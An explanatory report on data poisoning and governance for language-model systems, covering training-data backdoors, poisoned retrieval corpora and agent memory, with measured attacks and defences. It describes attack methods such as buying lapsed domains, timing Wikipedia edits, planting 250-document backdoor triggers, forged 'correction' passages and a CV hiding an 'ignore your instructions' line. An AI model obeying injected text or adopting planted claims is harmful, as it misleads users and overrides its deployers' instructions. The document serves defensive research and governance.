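# Governing the training, retrieval and memory data of language-model systems: poisoning defences and data governance

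## What are training, retrieval and memory data, and what is a trust boundary?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it receives with each request. Organisations that use these models usually add their own text. They train a model further on past records, connect it to a searchable collection of documents, or let it store notes between sessions. Anyone who can alter that text can alter the system's responses to users and, where it can take actions, what it does. Data governance for these systems covers who may add content, who is responsible for it, and how to remove it. The answers depend heavily on whether the content reaches the model through training, retrieval or memory.

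### Training data

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model works through a large body of text, much of it copied from the public web, and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than anyone reads before using it for training.

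Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as sample conversations with good answers or pairs of answers that people have ranked. A company that licenses a model can often fine-tune it further on its own records to teach it the company's vocabulary or way of handling a task.

Training on a record makes a diffuse change to the model's weights. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them word for word, but engineers cannot locate a given record in the weights. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, warns that inaccurate material can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one.

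### Retrieval data

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a corpus, meaning a managed body of text or records, and gives the model the passages it finds, without changing the model's weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide this process into six stages: outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the answer together with any later repair.

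Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and computes an embedding for each one (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025, *Securing RAG*). An embedding is a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. The system stores the chunks and their embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and a chunk's embedding *d*, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which approaches 1 as the two point the same way. The search keeps the highest-scoring chunks, a second model may reorder them, and the system pastes them into the prompt beside the user's question and the developer's instructions.

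A document in the index affects an answer only when the system retrieves it for a question, so one that resembles many questions can affect many answers. Correcting a document also corrects the answers that draw on it as soon as the index is updated, with no retraining, which is much of the reason companies like the method.

### Agent memory

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, letting it call tools such as a search engine or an email client and act on the results. Its short-term memory is the content of the current session, and its long-term memory is a store that remains after the session ends. Below, "agent memory" means the long-term store.

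Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the cycle as two equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ))

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x* and reads the relevant part *R* of its memory *M*. The model *π* then chooses an action *a*. An update rule *U* produces the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action and its outcome *o*. *U* may append, summarise or merge entries, resolve contradictions between them, or delete them. Because actions depend on memory and also change it, a single bad entry can affect many later steps.

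*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to its memory. It may store something because it is explicitly told to remember it. It may follow a standing instruction from its developer to save whatever seems relevant, in which case any incoming text can trigger a write. It may summarise a long conversation when the session ends or the text exceeds the model's limit. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure. Except when the agent follows an explicit order, the model decides what to store.

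Du gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns, each of which leaves a record. From those records, the agent derives a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days may have an express replacement. No manager wrote that rule, but the agent will apply it to the next customer.

Memory and retrieval share most of their technical parts, including the index and the search. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that retrieval historically drew on static sources maintained outside the system, while memory grew out of the agent's own activity, but that the line has blurred and researchers in both fields claim some of the same systems. For governance, a more reliable way to distinguish them is by who added the content, since people put documents into a corpus while an agent writes its own memories. Some research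 systems write experience into the model's weights instead of a text store, which puts that content on the training path.

### Where content changes hands

Engineers use the term "trust boundary" when they map a system to find where an attacker could get in. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. The system may need to validate or block data that crosses one. In practice, usage is looser. Threat Modeling Connect's *What’s your definition of ‘trust boundary’?* reports a survey in which 64% of respondents used the term for a group of things that trust one another, meaning the area rather than its edge.

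For data, it is more useful to think of a trust boundary as an edge, because a check has to be placed at a particular point. A trust boundary is a point where content passes from one party's control, or one level of trust, to another, whether or not anyone guards it. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* makes a similar point against Microsoft's narrower term "security boundary", which in practice has come to mean a boundary that the company has defended robustly for a long time.

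On the training path, content crosses a trust boundary when a dataset's compiler copies text written by strangers, and again when a provider (the organisation that develops a model) hands the finished weights to a deployer (one that uses them in its own work). The boundary is easy to overlook in the deployer's own records. For example, a service call transcript is stored in the company's database but includes the customer's words. Where a system learns continuously from its users, their chat messages also cross a boundary. NIST gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

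Retrieval has one trust boundary at ingestion, where a document enters the corpus, and another where a retrieved passage enters the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, advises developers to treat web pages, uploaded files and emails that reach the prompt as hostile, in contrast to vetted corpora with controlled access. This distinction depends on how well the corpus is vetted. If a corpus copies in suppliers' emails every night without vetting them, those emails are no safer than ones that reach the prompt directly.

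Memory adds its own trust boundary. Outside text enters an agent's session, is saved to the memory store, and comes back in a later session. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and that agents treat what they recall as trusted knowledge. The text therefore gains trust without anyone deciding to grant it. The store may also have several writers. *MemLineage* (2026) assumes a design in which the user, the agent itself and any permitted tool or upstream agent can each add entries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to agent systems in general, where the user's intent, the model's interpretation of it, outside content and the resulting actions do not stay within one trusted domain, and authority passes from stage to stage.

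| | Training data | Retrieval data | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Authors of web pages, dataset publishers, the provider, the deployer, and people whose words are in the deployer's records | Staff who add documents, and authors of any source that the system copies in automatically | The agent, its user, permitted tools and other agents; indirectly, the author of anything the agent reads |
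| How long content lasts | As long as anyone uses the weights or a model built on them | Until someone removes or replaces the document and updates the index | Across sessions, until it expires or someone deletes it; summaries may outlive the original entry |
| Who is affected | Potentially every user of the model | Anyone whose question brings up the passage | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
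| How easily it comes out | With difficulty: deleting the record leaves the weights unchanged | Fairly easily, if someone can find every copy, chunk and embedding | Easily for a single entry, less so for rules and procedures that the agent derived from it |

NIST distinguishes two ways to make a trained model unlearn a record. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to reduce the record's influence. Exact methods give the stronger guarantee but take more computing time.

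### Poisoning, prompt injection and honest error

Poisoning means deliberately placing or altering content so that a model that learns, retrieves or remembers it behaves as the attacker wants. NIST's glossary limits the term to the training stage, where corrupting a relatively small part of the data can be enough, and its taxonomy classifies corruption of a RAG corpus as indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" more widely, for planted content in documents, graphs and memories. Their usage suits an organisation that is responsible for all of its data stores. It also separates false documents from hidden commands, which need different checks.

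In a prompt injection, a model receives text as material to process but obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This works because developers put their instructions and the untrusted text in a single prompt, and the model enforces no boundary between them when it uses the prompt to predict the next token. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers fixed with queries that prevent data from running as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix.

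Injection and poisoning can occur separately or together. Suppose that a firm's travel assistant searches an index of company policies. A hotel owner who slips a false list of approved hotels into the index has poisoned it without injecting anything, because the list contains no instructions and the model uses it just as the firm intended. If a traveller instead asks the assistant to read a hotel's web page, and hidden text there instructs it to book a room, the injection need not last beyond the session. But the hidden text might also instruct the assistant to save the hotel as a standing preference, in which case the injection has poisoned the assistant's memory. Dash and colleagues stress that an injected command has to be present every time it is to work, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

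Suppose a clerk uploads last year's hotel list by mistake. The assistant makes the same bad bookings without any attack. NSA's guidance notes that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by malice, and it is often impossible to tell which from the content alone. Controls against tampering do little here, because a digital signature can prove that no one has changed the list since the clerk signed it, but not that the list is correct. Memory can even become unreliable without anyone outside the system writing to it. Du describes an agent that repeatedly condenses its history and, by about the third round, has lost an early instruction never to call the production database directly.

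### Data governance, data security and data quality

The Data Governance Institute's *Definitions of Data Governance* defines data governance as "the exercise of decision-making and authority for data-related matters". A longer definition on the same page refers to "decision rights and accountabilities" under agreed rules about who may do what with which information, when and how. Governance in this sense is narrower than day-to-day data management. It determines which decisions are needed and who makes them, typically a named owner for each body of data, with a steward for its upkeep. Management consists of making those decisions and carrying them out.

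Data security, in the US intelligence community definition that NSA quotes, is the ability to protect data from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Data quality is fitness for a purpose, usually judged by accuracy, currency, completeness and the credibility of the source. The clerk's outdated hotel list shows how security, quality and governance differ. The list may be perfectly secure, since an authorised person uploaded it and no one has tampered with it, but its quality is poor because it is out of date. Governance covers whether anyone has the right to withdraw it and the duty to notice that it has expired.

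### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer gives its 2,000 claims staff an assistant built on an outside provider's model. The insurer has fine-tuned the model on 40,000 transcripts of conversations between staff and customers so that it picks up the firm's tone and way of working through a claim. The assistant also searches an index of 60,000 documents: policy wordings, claims-handling guidance, repairers' price lists, assessors' reports and correspondence. For each staff member, it keeps a memory of preferences, open cases and lessons from earlier cases, which it rereads at the next session.

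Staff use the assistant to summarise claim files, answer questions about cover and draft letters. A person decides every claim and releases every payment. But customers, repairers and assessors, none of whom work for the insurer, write some of the text that the assistant is trained on, searches and keeps in memory.

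## How does poisoned content get in, and how much do technical defences stop?

Outsiders can write to much of the data a language model learns from or searches, so an attacker can poison a model without access to the model itself. The danger depends on how much poisoned text an attack needs and how much an attacker can place, and researchers have measured both.

### Getting poisoned text into training data

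Some of the largest training datasets list web addresses instead of including the content, because the content takes up too much storage or the compiler has no right to republish it. Each developer who uses such a dataset must download the content from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the content may have changed since the compiler saw it. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name can put anything at the old addresses.

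The researchers examined ten datasets of captioned images and priced the lapsed domains. For $60 a year, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million images. To test whether such a small share matters, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image classifier on it. The classifier mislabelled the target image in 60% of cases. The team also bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. It checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

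A second route requires an attacker to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes complete copies twice a month. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach each one and edit just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way. The altered tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset for language models. Nobody has reported an attack on that scale.

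Both gaps have inexpensive fixes. A dataset's compiler can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the downloading program can reject any file that doesn't match. This also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has resized. Like a digital signature, a hash does not show that the content is safe, so a page that someone poisoned before collection still passes. Publishers of snapshots can copy articles in random order, or hold new edits back for a while and drop those that moderators reverse. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

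### How many documents a backdoor needs

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed to create one as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could write and place. If the required share were the same for every model, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text.

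Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document began as ordinary prose and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it met the phrase. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first.

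The team measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. It is low for coherent prose and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the larger models trained on more clean text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one.

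The same pattern held for a different backdoor, in which a 6.9-billion-weight model switched from English to German at the trigger. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker chose. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks, so a company's usual tests would not reveal the backdoor.

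In the insurer's set of 40,000 transcripts, 250 poisoned ones would be about 0.6%. Nobody knows how many an attacker would need to plant a given behaviour in the insurer's model, but the evidence suggests that adding another 40,000 clean transcripts would not protect it.

The study did not test several of the steps between a poisoned web page and a compromised product. Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and earlier studies have reached different conclusions about this. In their own experiments, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly as training continued on clean text, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and an attack that makes an agent misuse a tool in one particular situation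 may need many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers also put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the study does not show how many would get past the filters that developers run on web text.

Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a chosen response without including that response in the training text, so a filter that searches the text for the bad output cannot find it. The remaining defences are to train the model further on clean data and to search the finished model for backdoors. That search is difficult when only the attacker knows the trigger.

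### Poisoning what a system searches

A poisoned document in a searchable corpus has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it for the question the attacker cares about, and the model must then adopt its claim in the answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, describe a tension between the two, since the text must match the question closely, be persuasive enough to change the answer, and still look like an ordinary document. Leaving aside the occasions when a model arrives at the attacker's answer by itself, the chance of success is

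P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) measured how often a system retrieves a poisoned passage and how often it then gives the false answer, using an index of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each test question, Korn added a false paragraph written to sound natural but not to manipulate the search. A standard system retrieved this paragraph for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, it gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn observed overall. When the paragraph was crafted for attack, the system retrieved it almost every time and gave the false answer to 83% of questions.

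The 2024 attack PoisonedRAG drew attention to the problem. Xu and colleagues report that it succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, with five poisoned passages per question. But the systems in that test retrieved only five passages, so the attacker's text could fill the whole context. As Korn notes, such a test shows whether a model follows the text it receives, not how it handles disagreement between sources.

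Later attacks need only one poisoned document. One of them, CorruptRAG, presents the true answer as an outdated belief that newer data has corrected, which undermines the honest passages beside it. The CorruptRAG paper reports success rates of 95% and 97% for two versions of the attack on Natural Questions. ToxicRAG, published in September 2026, tells a short story about how the accepted answer changed and invents authorities who endorse the new one. Lu and colleagues report success rates for it from 61% to 91% across three question sets and four small open models.

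Those last figures are better evidence for the second condition than for the first, because for Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 clean passages instead of the full 2.7 million, so the poisoned document had little competition in the search. They also tested no defences. Still, both attacks exploit a model's reliance on notices that one document overrides another, and no organisation can simply switch that off. A real price list carries a notice that it replaces the March edition, and real guidance includes an instruction to disregard earlier advice. A model that ignored such notices would give outdated answers, but if it follows all of them, it will also follow a forged one.

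### How much the design of the system matters

Most of this work attacked the simplest design, in which the system searches once and the model answers from the results. Korn gave the same crafted passages, one per question, to four designs, all built on GPT-5-mini. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue before another copy writes the answer. The agentic design lets the model search repeatedly and look for confirmation. The recursive design gathers every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, and has the model write small programs to sort and compare them.

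| Design | Correct answers with no attack | Attack success, plain false passage | Attack success, crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agentic, repeated search | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The two attack columns include only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the false passage, so the figures for the standard design differ slightly from those above.

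A plain false passage also reasonably represents an honest mistake, such as the clerk's outdated hotel list. Letting the model search again reduced the damage from such passages by more than two thirds, but the same design still failed on more than 40% of questions under deliberate attack.

The comparison has weak points, most of which Korn acknowledges. Korn's rebuilt version of the debate system differs from the original, and it left 41.4% of questions unanswered even with no attack, far worse than the system's inventors reported. The recursive design may have done well because of careful comparison or simply because 2,600 unpoisoned passages surrounded the false one, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The attacker also wrote each passage without knowing which design would process it, and an attacker who knew might do better.

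In every design, the model's answers seldom included a warning. Under the crafted attack, the standard system gave the right answer and flagged the conflict in 7.5% of cases, according to an automated judge, but checks against human labels suggest the true rate is about half that. A claims handler at the insurer would usually see a confident wrong answer with no warning.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

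The most direct defence removes bad passages after the search and before the model reads them. In some attacks, a program chooses individual tokens to raise the passage's search ranking, which produces nonsensical text that a filter can catch by its high perplexity. The filter is much less effective when a language model has written the poison in fluent prose. Xu and colleagues identify this as a general problem, because many defences still look for text that stands out even though attacks increasingly use text that fits the corpus.

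Newer filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. Two that were published within weeks of each other in 2026 are based on opposite assumptions about what poisoned passages look like.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that documents making the same false claim resemble one another. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the poisoned passages fell into a single cluster. The filter retrieves extra passages, groups them by similarity, and scores each group of three or more by multiplying its relevance to the question, its size (on a logarithmic scale) and its tightness. It then deletes the group with the highest score. With five poisoned passages per question and Llama-2-13B as the model, attack success fell from 77–87% to 2–8%.

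*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that most passages are clean and removes the outliers. A second, smaller model reads the question with each passage in turn, and the filter records how the passage shifts that model's internal state. The filter subtracts what all the shifts have in common, finds the centre of what remains, and keeps the passages nearest to it. The researchers prove that this removes all the poison if clean passages form a majority and the false claims differ enough from the true ones. With one poisoned passage among ten, the filter cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 32–61% to 3–11%. With four or more, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

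The two filters have opposite strengths and weaknesses. GuardRAG looks for coordinated groups of documents, so it has little to detect when there is only one false document. RAGSentinel finds the lone document, but once the attacker's passages are in the majority, the honest ones look odd. A company choosing between the filters would have to guess how many documents its attacker can place. The insurer, for example, would have to guess whether a dishonest repairer will send one false price list or a dozen.

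Both filters can also mistake good material for bad. When Jiao and colleagues filled the results with honest paraphrases of the correct answer, GuardRAG deleted many of them and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The insurer's index would resemble that test, because dozens of its policy wordings repeat the same clause. RAGSentinel may instead reject a correct document for being an outlier, such as a newly corrected one among nine stale ones. With no attack under way, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the question set. Each organisation has to decide in its review process how many such errors it can tolerate.

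Attackers can also adapt. When Jiao and colleagues let an attacker see the filter's decisions and choose less similar passages, the attacker's success rate against GuardRAG rose to 23%. Quan and colleagues report much smaller rises for RAGSentinel, but their attacker could not query the second model that the filter depends on.

### Weighting sources

A fluent false passage may be impossible to tell from a true one by its wording, but the two may come from very different sources. Some defences, such as RA-RAG, therefore weight each source by its credibility. In the simplest version, each passage adds its source's weight to the answer it supports, and the system picks the answer with the largest total.

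Suppose the insurer gives its own claims guidance a weight of 1 and supplier correspondence a weight of 0.1. Five poisoned emails from a repairer then have a combined weight of 0.5, less than a single page of guidance. With equal weights, the emails would outweigh that page five to one. But if someone files the repairer's text as claims guidance, the weighting helps the attacker, because that text then counts ten times as much as it would as supplier correspondence.

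The weights must be based on something the attacker cannot manipulate. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do not rely on a passage's search ranking or timestamp, because attackers can manipulate both. That leaves records of who supplied a document and by what route, which a filter cannot work out from the text. If a system lacks these records and infers reliability from agreement among passages, its protection again depends on how many passages are poisoned. ReliabilityRAG, for example, builds its answer from the largest consistent group of passages. In Jiao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 14% to 20% of attacks succeeded against it with three poisoned passages per question, and 37% to 46% succeeded with five.

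### Answering from each passage and voting

When a model reads all the passages together, one of them can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, proposed by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this by splitting the passages into groups of one or more. The model answers the question from each group separately and may reply that it does not know. The system then combines the answers.

Combining the answers is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repetition in a poisoned passage does not add votes. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold and prompts the model to answer again from those alone. For longer texts, a second version adds up the next-token probabilities that the model produces from each group of passages.

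Suppose a system uses plain voting, with one vote for each retrieved passage, and an attacker has placed five passages that all rank at the top of the search results. The defender's best case is that every clean passage supports the true answer.

| Passages retrieved | Poisoned | Clean | Best vote for the true answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 to 5 | The false answer wins |
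| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 to 5 | A tie, so no guarantee |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 to 5 | The true answer wins |

With five retrieved passages the voters never see the truth, and no way of counting can help. With twenty the defender seems comfortable, but real passages do not all support the right answer. Let *t* be the number of clean passages that vote for the true answer, *w* the number that vote for the most popular wrong one, and *p* the number of poisoned passages. The vote is safe only if

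*t* − *w* > *p*

Suppose that among the fifteen clean passages, eight support the true answer, four repeat a common mistake, and three say nothing useful. Without an attack, the true answer wins eight to four. An attacker who adds five passages supporting the common mistake can overcome that margin of four, and the mistake wins nine to eight. A new falsehood would have no support from the clean passages, so it would lose eight to five.

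Retrieving more passages therefore helps only if the extra ones, which rank lower, are useful. It also does nothing about an attacker who can place ten or fifty documents. Xiang and colleagues treat this as a limit on any method that relies on the passages alone, because even a careful human reader could not find the right answer when poisoned passages outnumber useful ones.

Within that limit, RobustRAG, unlike most defences, offers a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. The tests mainly used one poisoned passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of questions, whatever the poisoned passage contained. With no attack, it answered 71% correctly, about the same as an ordinary system. In trials with actual attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

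Other teams have since reported worse results for RobustRAG. Quan and colleagues, also using one poisoned passage among ten, found that attacks succeeded 3% to 40% of the time. The worst results all came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. On those questions RobustRAG was also much less accurate than a standard system when there was no attack, probably because a model that reads passages separately cannot combine their facts. Jiao and colleagues tested five poisoned passages among ten, the tied case described above, and found that attacks succeeded 30% to 76% of the time. On two of their three question sets, GPT-4o did slightly worse with RobustRAG than with no defence.

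### Keeping untrusted text away from the final answer

All these defences still let some model read raw text and write an answer from it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that this is the underlying weakness. They told a model to check the passages for contradictions, ignore suspicious passages, and say that it did not know when in doubt. This reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. In some cases the model noted the contradiction in its reasoning but still gave the false answer.

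Their alternative divides the work among four agents with different access:

1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and reduces them to cards, each holding one factual claim and its source.
2. The auditor sees only the cards and rejects claims that look risky.
3. The gate decides whether the surviving claims suffice to answer the question.
4. The synthesiser writes the answer from those claims and never sees a document.

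Suppose a repairer's document says that, after a thorough industry review, assessors everywhere now accept that bumper replacements need no inspection. The card would record only that bumper replacements need no inspection. This removes the persuasive framing and, in principle, any hidden command, but leaves the false claim for the auditor to stop.

The auditor computes a risk score for each claim,

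*R* = *I* × (1 − *S*)

where *I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and *S* is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects a claim when *R* exceeds 0.65. A false claim that strongly affects the answer (*I* = 0.9) and has no support (*S* = 0) scores 0.9 and fails. If the attacker adds enough supporting documents to bring *S* up to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and the claim passes. The formula has a cost for honest material too. A true fact that appears in only one document, like a particular repairer's hourly rate, scores exactly as an unsupported lie would.

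Across five question sets, Cordon-MAS reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG in the same test. But it used 2.8 times as much computation as a standard system and answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. It was right more often when it did answer, but over all questions it gave a correct answer to about 49%, against 53% for the standard system, which answered everything. That trade-off may be worthwhile for medical or legal questions, but claims staff who get no answer to four questions in ten might stop using the tool.

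The low rate also depends on the attacker working with a single document. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that confirmed one another, 70.3% of the false claims passed the auditor and 63.3% got through the whole system. A different attack, which used five documents per question that posed as corrections, had a success rate of 26% on a set of scientific claims and 0% on Natural Questions. The samples were small, mostly 50 questions per set, and the measured rate on the scientific claims ranged from 2% to 26.5% across random samples. The researchers conclude that once an attacker controls several sources, the system needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as verified provenance.

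The defences cannot be ranked reliably by their headline figures, because the research teams used different attacks, models, numbers of poisoned passages and definitions of success. A defence that lets through 5% of attacks in one paper may be weaker than one that lets through 15% in another. On Natural Questions alone, the attack success rate against an undefended system is 8.2% in Yu and colleagues' main test, 38% to 40% for PoisonedRAG in Quan and colleagues' tests, 83% in Korn's tests and 97% in the original PoisonedRAG result.

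### Where defences are missing

All the retrieval defences described so far act after the poisoned document is already in the index. That reflects research on the subject as a whole. Xu and colleagues collected 135 studies of secure retrieval, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 mainly present defences and 15 mainly evaluate them. They sorted each study by the stage at which it first intervenes:

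| Stage | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before any search | 42 | 4 |
| The search itself | 5 | 12 |
| Use of the retrieved passages | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content, and access control | 16 | 19 |

There are 42 attacks on the corpus, including several on agents' memory, but only four defences at that stage. Two of the defences concern provenance, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages behind it. Besides neglect, the imbalance is partly because a filter that runs after the search can be packaged as software and tested on a benchmark, while deciding whose documents may enter a corpus depends on the organisation.

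Besides the problem of fluent poison described above, the survey found another mismatch, between the questions that attacks target and those that defences are tested on. Of the 64 attacks, 31 target either questions the attacker cannot list in advance, such as anything a user might ask about a certain company, or private records whose contents the attacker does not yet know. Only 2 of the 56 defences address such broad aims, and both protect confidential content. The rest protect against attacks on particular questions or records chosen beforehand. RobustRAG is one of the few defences that have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

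The counts are best read as a rough pattern, and Xu and colleagues present their tables as a qualitative synthesis rather than exact measurements. Their review covers work up to 30 April 2026, so it predates Korn's comparison, GuardRAG and RAGSentinel. A language model did much of the screening, and the collection may underrepresent work in languages other than English. Experts chose 132 of the 552 papers that met the criteria and added three more from references, so a different choice could have shifted the proportions. The review counts each study only once, under its main point of intervention, which hides defences that work at several stages. It also covers research papers, so it leaves out the ordinary document control that companies may already practise before anything reaches an index.

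## Why is a set of security controls not a data-governance programme?

Official security guidance covers topics that most research on retrieval defences leaves out, such as where data comes from, how to store it and who can open it. An organisation can follow all of this guidance and still lack a data-governance programme. A control is a single safeguard, such as a filter, a signature or an access rule, and it only carries out a decision that someone has to make first. Published lists of controls seldom specify who makes that decision. Many failures also involve no tampering, so the system can give wrong answers even when every control works as designed.

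### Ten practices from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended ten practices for securing AI data. Each practice depends on a decision that the agencies do not spell out. The right-hand column below lists these decisions.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Decision it depends on |
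|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources where possible, and log every change in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite | Which source is authoritative on which subject |
| Integrity checks | Compare hashes to detect changes in storage or transit | Which version is the approved original |
| Digital signatures | Sign the original, and have whoever revises it sign the revision | Who may make a revision |
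| Trusted infrastructure | Isolate sensitive operations and trust no user or device by default | Which operations are sensitive |
| Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity, restrict access to match, and generally classify AI output at the level of its input | How sensitive each document is, and who needs it |
| Encryption | Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing | Who may hold the keys |
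| Secure storage | Use devices with certified cryptographic modules | How much protection each dataset warrants |
| Privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise, or train without pooling the data | How much accuracy to give up for privacy |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or retiring them | When to retire data, and which copies count |
| Risk assessment | Reassess risks continually against standard frameworks | How much risk is acceptable, and who acts on the findings |

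To protect the supply chain, the agencies also advise organisations to check datasets for false or malicious material before taking them in, and to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. The guidance also covers duplicates, missing metadata (information about a dataset, such as its purpose and collection method) and drift, a change in a system's inputs that makes a model less accurate over time.

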